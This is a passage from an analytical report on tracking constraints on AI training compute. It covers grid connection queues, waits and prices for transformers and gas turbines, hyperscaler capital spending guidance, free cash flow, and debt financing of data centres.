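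Epoch AI takes the opposite view. A December 2025 article in *AI energy use*, a collection of its research, describes power as less of a bottleneck than most people think. That fits its 2024 estimates, in which developers could buy much more power within a few years. The small cost of on-site power also supports this view. Epoch AI also found that the record power capacity for an AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the power needed to train frontier models was doubling about once a year. The largest sites have therefore kept up with the largest training runs so far.

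That comparison is not decisive, because a training run cannot use more power than its site has. The two trends would match even if developers had wanted to grow faster and could not. Developers could also get around a site's power limit by splitting a run between sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

The two sides disagree less when each claim is tied to a year. For a site that has to open in 2027, a missing connection, turbine or permit can limit the training run no matter how much the developer is willing to pay. For 2030, Epoch AI's argument is stronger, since a premium of a few per cent should attract new supply if regulators allow it. An analyst can track which side is right by comparing the promised and actual opening dates of on-site power plants. If most open within a few months of their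 target, developers can get around grid limits by paying for on-site power, but repeated delays like the one at Project Jupiter would mean that they can't.

### Answers to the five questions

| Question | Queue length | Waiting times | Signed agreements and deposits | Power deals and on-site plants | Capacity auctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication lag | About a month in Texas, six months for the national count of power plants | About six months, for requests made years ago | About a month after each quarter | Days, but often without the price | Very short |
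| Lead over training compute | Years, if the project exists | Roughly the wait itself | Two to five years | Months for existing plants, up to five years or more for new ones | About two years |
| False alarms | Growth from 63 to 474 GW; falls after rule changes | Shorter waits before withdrawal once old projects have left | Large contracts that lack finance | Deals made for clean power or a fixed price | The 2.5% price fall of July 2026 |
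| Frontier training or all computing? | All large consumers, including factories and crypto miners | Mostly power plants | All large consumers | All computing | All electricity use in the region |
| Who can distort it? | Developers with duplicate requests, and politicians who pause approvals | Grid operators that change their procedures | Utilities that want to justify investment | Companies that announce unbuilt plants | Officials who set the ceiling, and utilities with inflated forecasts |
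| Timeliness | Medium | Low | High | High | High |
| Reliability for scarcity of power | Low | Medium | Medium to high, depending on the penalty for leaving | Medium | High for the shortfall, low for the price at the ceiling |
| Reliability for which input binds | Low | Low | Medium, if the developer's finances are checked | High if opening dates are tracked | Low |

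## Reading lead times for transformers and gas turbines

A developer with a signed grid agreement, or a permit for its own power plant, still has to buy heavy electrical machinery before any power flows. The lead time, or the wait from order to delivery, is now several years for the largest machines. A place in a factory's order book usually costs more than a place in a grid queue, so order books should contain fewer projects that will never be built. They still contain some, and many of the real projects have nothing to do with AI.

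### What the machines do, and why factories expand slowly

Electricity travels long distances at very high voltage to reduce losses, and transformers change the voltage at each end. A generator step-up transformer raises the voltage of a power plant's output for the transmission lines. A large power transformer lowers it at the data centre's substation, and smaller distribution transformers lower it further for individual buildings. Gas turbines generate electricity for the grid or directly at the data centre. Heavy-duty turbines are the largest and most efficient, while aeroderivatives, which are based on jet engines, are smaller and quicker to install.

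Large transformers are difficult to mass-produce. In *The Bottleneck You Can't Code Your Way Out Of*, Kahn describes them as bespoke, hand-wound machines that weigh hundreds of tons. Their cores need a special electrical steel that only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, produces. New factories also take years to build. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* that Hitachi Energy planned to start building a $528 million plant in Mississippi in late 2026 and begin production in 2029. The plant's largest model will handle about 160 MW, so a 1 GW campus would need at least seven.

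Only GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make large gas turbines. GE Vernova (2026) planned to raise its output from 3 GW to 5 GW a quarter (20 GW a year) in the second half of 2026. It then expects to reach 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. For the first increase, it installed 325 new machines and began hiring workers a year ahead. The next increase depends on castings and forgings from suppliers, who may also be short of capacity. The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment* reports that Trench, a maker of high-voltage grid components that GE Vernova is buying, has a backlog of nearly $5 billion on yearly revenue of $1.4 billion, with some orders booked for the 2030s.

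Manufacturers also worry about building too much. Tunguz quotes a Siemens manager who expects the company to lose market share if it builds too little and to be stuck with fixed costs if it builds too much. EUCI reports that a BNP Paribas analyst told Utility Dive that GE Vernova's increase to 30 GW will depend on firm orders.

### Current waits and prices

Most published transformer lead times come from the research firm Wood Mackenzie, which surveys buyers. *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* (National Law Review) gives the firm's figures for the second quarter of 2025. Two later figures, both second-hand, suggest that waits have grown. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites the consultancy PwC for waits of up to four years. *It Can Take Three Years to Replace a Giant Grid Transformer* (Energy News Beat) gives more than 160 weeks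 for step-up units but names no source.

| Machine | Wait | Price | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks on average | Up 77% since 2019 | Q2 2025 |
| Large power transformer, high capacity | Up to four years | Up about 80% in five years | May 2026 |
| Generator step-up transformer | 144 weeks on average | – | Q2 2025 |
| Generator step-up transformer | Over 160 weeks | – | Early 2026 |
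| Distribution transformer | Probably shorter, as supply was 10% below demand, against 30% for power transformers | – | 2025 |
| Heavy gas turbine (GE Vernova) | Most slots through 2030 sold by year-end | Orders over 20% dearer than in late 2025, all gas turbines | July 2026 |
| Aeroderivative turbine (GE Vernova) | Perhaps two years less than a heavy turbine | More per kilowatt than a heavy turbine | July 2026 |

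People keep citing the survey figures long after their date. In August 2026, *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gave 128 and 144 weeks as the current averages. These may still have been roughly right, but an analyst who saw the same number in two successive years could wrongly conclude that waits had stopped growing. Kahn wrongly attributes a 274% rise in demand since 2019 to high-capacity transformers in general. That figure is for step-up units, while demand for power transformers as a whole rose 119%.

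The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly producer price index for transformers about two weeks after the month ends. It is more timely than the surveys, but it combines many sizes and so can hide a shortage of the largest. It is also separate from the headline index for all producers, which rose 6.5% in the year to May 2026. The lender CoBank found that prices of key utility components had risen faster than that headline index since 2020.

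Among the turbine makers, GE Vernova has the most useful disclosures because it separates firm orders from slot reservations. A slot reservation holds a place in the production schedule for a down payment, and the customer can later convert it into an order. The table combines the company's quarterly results, including those in GE Vernova (2026), with an October forecast reported in dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*.

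| End of | Total under contract, GW | Firm orders | Reservations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 55 | – | – |
| September 2025 | 62 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 83 | About half | About half |
| March 2026 | 100 | 44 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 116 | 53 | 63 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | At least 130 | More than half | Less than half |

GE Vernova's backlog in dollars is less informative because it includes servicing, which made up $93 billion of the $197 billion reached in September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд на фоне роста продаж*.

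Siemens Energy had also sold its turbine output through 2029, with orders stretching to 2031, according to Tunguz. Mitsubishi Heavy is modernising its turbine production to meet demand from AI data centres. Smaller machines are harder to track. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said he did not know how much generating capacity they would add over the next five to six years. If smaller machines add a lot, the waits for heavy turbines will make power look scarcer than it is.

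### From a quoted wait to a date

A wait becomes useful once the analyst turns it into the first month in which a new cluster could train:

earliest training date = order date + wait for the slowest machine + work at the site + time to start the cluster

Suppose a developer orders on 1 December 2026 and compares three ways to power a new site. GE Vernova expects to have sold more than half of its 2031 slots by then, so the example assumes a heavy turbine that ships in September 2031. Strazik said a heavy turbine could take another 18 months at the site and an aeroderivative about six, and his illustration had them shipping 24 months apart. The example also assumes that a substation transformer takes six months to install. The last month is for bringing Rubin systems into production, which took the quickest cloud companies a month, according to Nvidia.

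| Step | Grid connection | Aeroderivatives on site | Heavy turbine on site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turbine arrives | – | September 2029 | September 2031 |
| Transformer arrives | May 2029 (128 weeks) | September 2029 (144 weeks) | September 2029 (144 weeks) |
| Work at the site | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Power available | November 2029 | March 2030 | March 2033 |
| Training can start | December 2029 | April 2030 | April 2033 |

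The grid connection looks fastest, but only if the utility has already approved the site and has spare power. If the transformer takes four years instead of 128 weeks, training cannot start until July 2031. At the heavy-turbine site, the transformer arrives two years before the turbine, so a quicker transformer would not bring the start date forward. With aeroderivatives, the transformer and turbine arrive in the same month, so a delay to either delays the site.

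None of these orders would help a training run in 2027 or 2028. Power for those years depends on machines that someone, not necessarily the developer, ordered long ago. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed a contract to sell Microsoft their electricity. The quoted wait applies to a customer who orders today, and a developer can avoid it by making a deal with someone who ordered earlier.

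### Why buyers order twice

In January 2026, GE Vernova's turbines were sold out through 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). The company expected to be mostly sold out through 2030 by the end of 2026. A customer who delayed its order from January to December would therefore receive its turbine about two years later. This gives customers a reason to order before a project is certain, or to order the same machine from two manufacturers and cancel one.

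When a manufacturer rations a scarce product, customers order more than they need and cancel the excess once supply improves. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang analysed this behaviour in 1997 as one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than final demand, and the variation grows with each step up the supply chain. The other causes they identified were forecasts that extrapolate from recent orders, ordering in large batches, and price changes that lead customers to stock up.

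A made-up example shows how much duplicate orders can distort quoted waits. Two factories each make 100 transformers a year, and together they have 400 on order, a wait of two years. Customers need 220 a year, but they start placing every order at both factories. After two years, the factories have delivered the original 400 and have 880 more on order, so they quote a wait of 4.4 years. Half of those orders are duplicates. When customers cancel them, the wait drops to 2.2 years, although no factory has expanded and no customer has given up a project.

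Honest customers also lengthen the wait because they have to order further ahead, as they do in grid queues. Tunguz applies the bullwhip effect to the whole data centre supply chain and warns that makers of equipment with long lead times are the most exposed to overcapacity when demand falls. He counts over $2 billion of American transformer expansions and expects these and new turbine lines to deliver in 2027 and 2028.

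### Separating orders from insurance

The conversion of reservations into firm orders is probably the best test of whether demand for turbines is real. Strazik said GE Vernova does not book an order until the customer has a firm path to meeting its schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. In the second quarter of 2026, customers converted 10 GW, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Reservations still grew from 56 to 63 GW, so customers must have made about 17 GW of new ones. GE Vernova signed 20 GW of new agreements in total, which means most of them were reservations and there were hardly any cancellations. However, a manufacturer can resell a cancelled slot and still report a stable total, so analysts should look for cancellations separately.

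Down payments are another useful sign. In the same quarter, changes in working capital, mainly down payments, brought GE Vernova $6.4 billion in cash. That would be $320,000 per megawatt across the 20 GW of new agreements, more than six times the deposit for the Texas grid study. The true figure for turbines is probably lower, because some of the money was for grid equipment. Like grid deposits, down payments are strong evidence only if customers lose the money when they cancel.

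The cash also shows up quickly in the accounts. Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026) reports that GE Vernova raised its 2026 free cash flow forecast to $11.5–12.5 billion in July and to $16–17 billion in October. A sharp fall in down payments would be an early warning that customers were losing interest, although cash flow can also fall because the company has few slots left to sell.

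Prices are a third test, since a buyer who only wants insurance is less likely to accept a steep increase. So far, buyers have accepted one. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews. Part of the increase comes from customers buying more aeroderivatives and more equipment around each turbine. Reported prices also lag demand, because an order that comes from a reservation reflects terms agreed earlier, so they could keep rising for several quarters while demand weakens.

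### What a shorter wait could mean

Data centres make up only about 20% of GE Vernova's gas turbine customers. If that is also their share of the 116 GW under contract, and all of them cancelled, the order book would shrink by 23 GW, little more than a year's output. The 20% excludes utilities that buy turbines to serve data centres, so AI's true share is higher. But buyers in Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are also waiting, so long lead times for turbines could easily outlast an AI boom. In the company's electrification business, which includes transformers, data centres accounted for over a third of orders in the first half of 2026.

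Transformer demand also comes from outside AI. Li's *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction* cites a finding that large American power transformers are more than 40 years old on average. European grid operators plan to add 2,820 transformers by 2035, with demand growing fastest between 2028 and 2032. Waits could lengthen in those years even if AI developers ordered no transformers.

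When waits do shorten, an analyst has to find out whether factories have caught up or buyers have left. The two cases differ in several ways:

| Sign | Factories have caught up | Buyers have left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shipments | Rise | Stay flat, then fall |
| New orders and down payments | Hold steady | Fall |
| Reservations | Turn into firm orders | Lapse |
| Prices | Ease slowly | Drop as sellers discount empty slots |

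If buyers cancelled many duplicate orders, the order books would look like the second case, but data centre construction would continue. New production lines should open in 2027 and 2028, so shorter waits in those years would not by themselves be evidence of weaker demand.

A single quarter's orders can also be misleading. GE Vernova's electrification orders fell 9% in the third quarter of 2026 while its total orders rose 96%, and finanzen.at's *GE Vernova's Orders Jumped 96%* (2026) described the fall as probably unimportant. New turbine agreements also slowed, from about 20 GW in each of the first two quarters to roughly 12 GW in the third, judging by ServerNews's year-to-date total of 52 GW. But the company had few early slots left to sell and raised its year-end forecast from 125 to 130 GW, which suggests a shortage of slots rather than customers.

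### Answers to the five questions

| Question | Transformer waits | Turbine order books | Conversions and down payments | Equipment prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication lag | Months, and writers repeat old surveys for a year or more | Three to four weeks after each quarter | Three to four weeks after each quarter | Two weeks for the US index, three to four for turbine makers |
| Lead over training compute | Two and a half to four years | Three to six years | Two to six years | Uncertain, because prices reflect old agreements |
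| False alarms | A sudden fall when buyers cancel duplicates | Slower signing when slots run out | Lower cash flow after a rush of reservations | Increases caused by a change in the mix of machines |
| Frontier training or all computing? | All electricity use | All electricity use, with data centres about a fifth of GE Vernova's customers | All electricity use | All electricity use |
| Who can distort it? | Buyers who order twice, and sellers who want to hurry them | Buyers who reserve early, and makers that resell cancelled slots | Makers that change their deposit terms | Makers, to a small extent |
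| Timeliness | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Reliability for scarcity of power | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reliability for which input binds | Low | Low | Medium, if data centre customers are counted separately | Low |

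## Reading capital spending guidance

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, four of the largest buyers of AI equipment, announce every quarter how much capital spending they expect. They spent over $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their forecasts are the closest public figure to the money term in the formula for cluster size. But a company also spends less than it planned when chips or buildings arrive late, so a lower forecast can mean a shortage of any of the three inputs.

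### What counts as capital spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as servers and buildings. Capex guidance is a company's public forecast of its capex. Executives give it with their quarterly results, three to four weeks after the quarter ends. Companies usually give the first figure for a calendar year around the end of January and revise it on later earnings calls. Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, also forecasts the coming quarter.

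The largest omission from capital spending guidance is leases. Microsoft (2026) counts finance leases as capex, but not operating leases. Broadly, a finance lease covers most of an asset's useful life, so accountants treat it like a purchase. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease that used to cover a building's whole life now covers only 60% of it, so more leases will count as operating leases and drop out of capex. This change alone lowered the company's forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion. Fortune (2026) said the actual investment would stay the same, and CFO Dive also attributed the lower figure to accounting.

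In June 2026, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centres, according to techstock01's newsletter *Microsoft*, which cites the company's annual filing. That is almost twice Microsoft's capex forecast for the year.

Joint ventures can also keep data centre spending out of a company's capex. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. The other owners' share, about $33 billion, will not appear in Meta's capex during construction. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's own 20% would appear there.

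Rented computing may or may not count as capex. Microsoft signed a contract worth nearly $20 billion with the neocloud Nebius, as udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* reports. Late deliveries from neoclouds lowered Microsoft's reported capex in October, so the company evidently counts at least some of these contracts as finance leases. A contract that counts as a service would normally be an operating expense, outside capex.

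The four companies also define capital spending differently. Meta includes its finance lease repayments, while Amazon forecasts cash spending. Fitzgerald puts Amazon's third-quarter capex at $78.7 billion including finance leases, but the *Financial Times* figure, as reported by Finance.ua, is $75.8 billion. Differences of a few billion dollars between two published totals are therefore not worth investigating.

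### How far past forecasts missed

Microsoft's quarterly forecasts are the easiest to check because each covers only three months.

| Quarter | Forecast | Spent | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2025 | $30 billion | $34.9 billion | +16% |
| April–June 2026 | About $40 billion | $41 billion | +2.5% |
| July–September 2026 | Over $50 billion | $45.2 billion | −10% or more |

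Directions on Microsoft (2025) and SiliconANGLE (2025) both report the first miss. Because errors of this size occur in both directions, a single quarter that is 10% off is weak evidence by itself.

Annual forecasts have mostly been too low. In October 2025 Meta raised its forecast for that year from $66–72 billion to $70–72 billion, as Insider.gr's *Meta* reports. Alphabet raised its own from $85 billion to $91–93 billion, if an AI-generated call summary at Moomoo is right. The same thing happened in 2026:

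| Company | January forecast for 2026 | July | October | Spent July–September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |

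Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each raised the midpoint of their capital spending forecasts by 10% to 12% between January and October. Increases of that size are normal in a boom, so they are weak evidence of any shift in the binding constraint. A cut is much rarer and deserves more attention.

### First words on 2027

In October the companies usually describe the next year's capital spending in words, then give a figure in January. An analyst can interpret wording that looks vague by comparing last year's wording with the figures that followed.

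| Company | On 2026, in October 2025 | Rise from 2025 forecast to first 2026 forecast | On 2027, in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Should increase | 60% | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | Significant increase | 96% | "increase significantly" |
| Meta | Significantly higher | 76% | "continue investing aggressively" |

The percentages compare midpoints, and Amazon's uses the $125 billion in CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* as its starting figure. Even plain "increase" turned out to mean 60% that year. But three companies in one boom year are a small sample, and another 60% increase would now take far more money. Meta's wording was also more cautious than the year before. Meta (2026) said it was still working on its 2027 budget and capacity plans.

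Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend a trillion dollars in 2027. That would be 35% to 39% more than their 2026 forecasts, well below last year's increases. Other reported figures are less well supported. udn reports that Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, but its quote from Alphabet's finance chief includes no number. The same article gives Microsoft's $170 billion as a 2027 figure, whereas *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives it as the forecast for calendar 2026.

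The four companies are only part of the market. SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, planned to invest $88.1 billion that year and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. Private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not have to publish guidance, so their plans show up mainly in the spending of the companies that rent them machines.

### Why the reason matters more than the size

Between April and October 2026, Microsoft's capital spending forecast for the year fell from $190 billion to $170 billion. Of the $20 billion drop, $15 billion came from a change in lease accounting and $5 billion from rented capacity that arrived late. The lower forecast therefore didn't show that the company was running short of money or losing confidence in AI.

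The delay had already shown up in the third quarter, when Microsoft's capex came in below its own forecast (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reported that Amy Hood, the company's finance chief, blamed late "GPU-as-a-Service contracts". She expected spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because the delayed capacity would arrive then.

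Other results from the same quarter support her explanation. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%, above the roughly 45% the company had forecast in July. If customers had been losing interest, growth would more likely have fallen short of the forecast. Microsoft also had $18.6 billion left after paying for its capex, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain why it spent $5 billion less.

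The shortfall therefore points to physical limits, at least on Microsoft's side. It is less clear why the suppliers were late. Mint notes that electricity shortages and local opposition have held up several AI data centres, while udn describes weeks of nervous trading in neocloud shares, as investors worried that higher interest rates would make borrowing too expensive and that lenders might pull back. A neocloud that cannot get a loan also delivers late, and its customer would probably describe that delay in the same way. The analyst should therefore check the supplier's own accounts before blaming power or chips.

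Meta and Alphabet also spent less in the third quarter than analysts had predicted. Meta spent $35 billion instead of the expected $41 billion, according to Sözcü's *Meta’nın kârı beklentinin yüzde 50 altında kaldı*, and Alphabet was almost $4 billion short. Neither company lowered its forecast for the year. To meet those forecasts, Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, 23% to 42% more than in the third, and Meta $49–59 billion, 41% to 70% more. Either could easily miss its forecast if equipment arrives in January instead of December.

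A company that cut spending for lack of funds would still have more demand than it could serve, but it would probably postpone buildings as well as servers and start looking for partners to share the cost. It would also have no reason to promise that the spending would return two quarters later. None of the four companies announced a cut like that in October 2026.

### Wording to look for in earnings calls

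Executives rarely name a binding constraint, but the terms they use differ with the cause.

| Cause | Typical wording | Example from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late chips, power or buildings | Spending moves to a later quarter and plans stay the same | Microsoft's delayed rented capacity, October |
| Lack of money | Self-funded growth, outside partners, promises about free cash flow | Oracle's plan for 2029, below |
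| Doubts about demand or returns | Slower purchases, pacing, flexibility | None of the four in October; Hood described the option in July |
| Higher prices | Component costs | Microsoft, April |
| Accounting | Useful lives, reclassified leases | Microsoft, July |

udn reports that Oracle expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, when its growth should no longer need outside funding. A company with unlimited access to money would have little reason to link its building plans to its funding. This is only mild evidence that funding limits Oracle's building, since the peak is still ahead and Oracle plans to add 7 GW of data centres over the next few years.

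Analysts' questions can be as informative as executives' answers. In October an analyst asked Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, about the cost of growth, and he replied, "We can fund this plan". If such questions become more common, investors are probably starting to see money as the limit, whatever executives reply.

Phrases that a company repeats every quarter are less useful. Hood said in July that demand had exceeded supply for several quarters, and she said again in October that it did. Dropping the phrase would be informative. A later cut in spending guidance would then suggest weaker demand, whereas if she were still repeating the phrase, the explanation would more likely be money or late deliveries.

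### From dollars to GPUs

Even an accurate spending forecast overstates the growth in computing when prices rise. Microsoft spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast about $40 billion for April to June 2026, 7% more. But Reuters reported in April that about $5 billion of the forecast came from higher chip prices. Without them, the forecast would have been about $35 billion, so the planned spending would buy about 7% less than Microsoft bought in late 2025.

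The comparison is rough, because Microsoft did not state its baseline prices and the late-2025 quarter may already have included some increases. The company put the effect at $25 billion for all of 2026. At Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion a gigawatt, that would have paid for half a gigawatt of AI computing. Analysts can use memory prices to make a similar adjustment for companies that do not publish one.

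How a company divides its capital spending between servers and buildings shows what it can get now. Servers are in use within months, while a building may take years to finish. A company that lacks powered buildings is therefore likely to spend a larger share on construction. One that spends mostly on servers probably has powered buildings to put them in.

Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking in the third quarter of 2026. At Microsoft, short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up half of capital spending a year earlier, about two thirds over the next three quarters, and then 75%. udn reads this as a decision to favour equipment that produces revenue quickly.

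The latest rise in the share of short-lived assets, from two thirds to 75%, may be only an accounting effect. The new lease rule removed $15 billion of building leases from the 2026 forecast. Because it took effect in July, it should lower reported spending by about $7.5 billion in each of the last two quarters. Adding that amount back to the third quarter's $45.2 billion reduces the share to 64%, close to the earlier two thirds. The earlier rise from a half to two thirds is more likely to be real, although higher component prices contributed to it.

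Companies can also reverse their guidance more quickly when most of the spending is on servers. Hood told analysts in July that Microsoft could respond to weaker demand by slowing its purchases of processors, which have shorter lead times than buildings. If spending on buildings falls while spending on servers stays high, next year's clusters may be unaffected, but those of 2029 probably won't grow as much.

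Purchase commitments extend further into the future than capex guidance. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to buy $924 billion of goods and services in future years, more than 4.5 times its 2026 capex forecast. It had another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. Like Nvidia's supply commitments, these are contracts, so they are firmer than a forecast.

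Only part of the $924 billion is future capex. The agreements cover energy and inventory as well as equipment, and some of the inventory is for TPUs, AI chips that Alphabet designs and now sells to other companies. The total also isn't broken down by year, so it cannot by itself show whether spending will peak in 2027 or 2030. Adding it to the commitments of chip companies such as Nvidia could count the same spending twice, because a customer's order and the supplier's order for parts can be two steps in the same purchase.

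Large commitments can help shift the binding constraint from physical supply to money. As a company reserves more chips and electricity for several years ahead, it becomes less likely to run short of either. But it has to pay for them even if its revenue is lower than expected, so it becomes more likely to run short of money.

### Free cash flow below zero

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capex. While it is positive, the company can fund its capex with cash from operations. Once it turns negative, the company has to use savings, borrow, or sell shares or other assets to pay for the rest.

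Free cash flow was negative at three of the four companies in the third quarter of 2026. The figures for Amazon and Microsoft come from the *Financial Times* via Finance.ua.

| Company | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together went from a surplus of $36.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 to a deficit of about $45 billion a year later.

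Amazon's free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, then to $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March 2026. Amazon had an outflow of $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June and $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. Entrepreneur's *Meta's Stock Just Took an Unexpexted Hit. Here's Why Investors Are Spooked* reports that Meta's quarterly free cash flow had dropped from $8.55 billion to $784 million by the second quarter. An analyst who followed the trend would have had several months' notice of the negative figures in October.

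Some of the deficit was temporary. Alphabet's third quarter included a European fine and payments for TPU inventory that it expects to sell. The trailing twelve-month figure, which smooths out such payments, was still positive for the four companies combined, at $62 billion, down from $151 billion one quarter earlier.

Negative free cash flow alone does not show that money is the binding constraint, because these companies have savings. Meta held $82.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. If its operations again bring in $32.8 billion in the fourth quarter and it spends the $49–59 billion its forecast implies, it will use up $16–26 billion of those savings. At that rate, they would last three to five quarters. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because Meta expects higher revenue in the fourth quarter, but analysts already expected a cash outflow of more than $20 billion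 in 2027 if capex reached $174 billion. Raymond James thought capex could reach $280 billion.

Once a company relies on outside finance, investors have a say in how much it builds. Alphabet and Meta both plan large sales of securities. Meta is also creating a class of non-voting shares, and its release lists raising capital as their first use. But the shares are also meant to let Mark Zuckerberg sell stock without losing control, so they are not clear evidence that Meta is short of money. A company's share price affects how much it can raise. Alphabet's fell almost 13% after its October results, so it would have to issue about 15% more shares to raise the same amount.

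Microsoft expects free cash flow to remain positive through June 2027, and investors will probably treat that forecast as a promise. If meeting it starts to limit purchases, Microsoft could cut its capex for financial reasons even while banks are still willing to lend to it.

### Answers to the five questions

The leads in the table are estimates based on how long servers and buildings take to start working.

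| Question | Annual guidance | Reasons for revisions | Servers and buildings | Purchase commitments | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication lag | None for the forecast, but three months between updates | None | Three to four weeks after each quarter | Three to four weeks after each quarter | Three to four weeks after each quarter |
| Lead over training compute | Six to eighteen months | Up to a year | Months for servers, one to three years for buildings | One year to several | A year or more, if outside finance becomes scarce |
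| False alarms | Microsoft's fall from $190 billion to $175 billion | A supplier's lack of funds that looks like a power delay | Microsoft's jump to 75% after the lease change | Growth from energy contracts or chips for resale | Fines and inventory payments |
| Frontier training or all computing? | All capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses | Mostly all computing | All computing | All computing, and some goods for resale | The whole company |
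| Who can distort it? | Executives who want to impress or calm investors | Executives who would rather blame suppliers | Finance departments that reclassify leases | Companies, to a small extent | Companies that lease instead of buying |
| Timeliness | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reliability for scarcity of money | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium, if savings are counted |
| Reliability for which input binds | Low | High if revenue and suppliers' accounts agree | Medium after correction for prices and leases | Low | Low |

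## Reading credit spreads and debt issuance

AI companies now depend on outside investors, who treat strong and weak borrowers very differently. On 29 October 2026, investors placed $115 billion of orders for a $25 billion Microsoft bond. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 yielded about 14.2% that day, more than twice the rate on Microsoft's longest bond (Walter and Zoller, 2026, *Microsoft-Aktie*). An analyst who looked at only one of these companies could easily misjudge whether money was scarce.

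### Who borrows, and against what

Hyperscalers get most of their outside money from ordinary corporate bonds. Their sales topped $100 billion in 2025, mostly with maturities over five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. AI companies and their landlords also borrow in other ways:

| Form of debt | Typical borrower | What lenders rely on | Example |
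| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate bonds | Hyperscalers | The whole company's income | Microsoft, $25 billion, October 2026 |
| Project company debt | A joint venture that owns the buildings | Rent from a long lease, sometimes a guarantee | Meta and Blue Owl, $27 billion, October 2025 |
| Private placements, sold directly to insurers and similar investors | Data centre landlords | Rent | QTS, November 2026 |
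| Chip finance | Neoclouds and AI developers | The GPUs and the contracts to rent them | SpaceX, $32 billion, November 2026 |
| Junk-rated and convertible bonds | Neoclouds, SoftBank | The company's growth | CoreWeave, $4.2 billion, September 2026 |

Hyperscalers can keep debt off their balance sheets by using project companies, such as Meta's joint ventures in Louisiana and Texas. Investors put in some equity and the project company borrows the rest. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler's long lease commits it to payments much like those on a loan.

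KBRA, a rating agency, describes a similar arrangement at QTS, a data centre operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone. QTS pooled 12 data centres with 493.5 MW as security for up to $7.6 billion of debt, or about $15 billion of debt per gigawatt, excluding servers, which the tenants supply. The tenants have high credit ratings and initial leases of 15 to 20 years, so the rent is fairly safe. But most of the debt is interest-only, so QTS will probably have to refinance it at whatever rates apply when it matures.

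Companies can also sell shares to raise money they never have to repay. Meta planned up to $95 billion of share sales in autumn 2026, according to Protos' *AI companies rush to borrow cash as stocks crash* (2026). Oracle sold about $10 billion of shares alongside $10 billion of bonds. Its share price had dropped 55% from the year's peak. Selling at that price is a costly workaround that suggests a shortage of money, though Oracle may also have wanted to protect its credit rating.

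### From a spread to a default probability

A bond's yield is the yield on a government bond of similar length plus the credit spread, the extra yield that investors demand because the borrower might not repay. A credit default swap (CDS) puts a separate price on the risk of default. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At a premium of 1,314 basis points, or 13.14%, insuring $1 million of CoreWeave's debt costs $131,400 a year.

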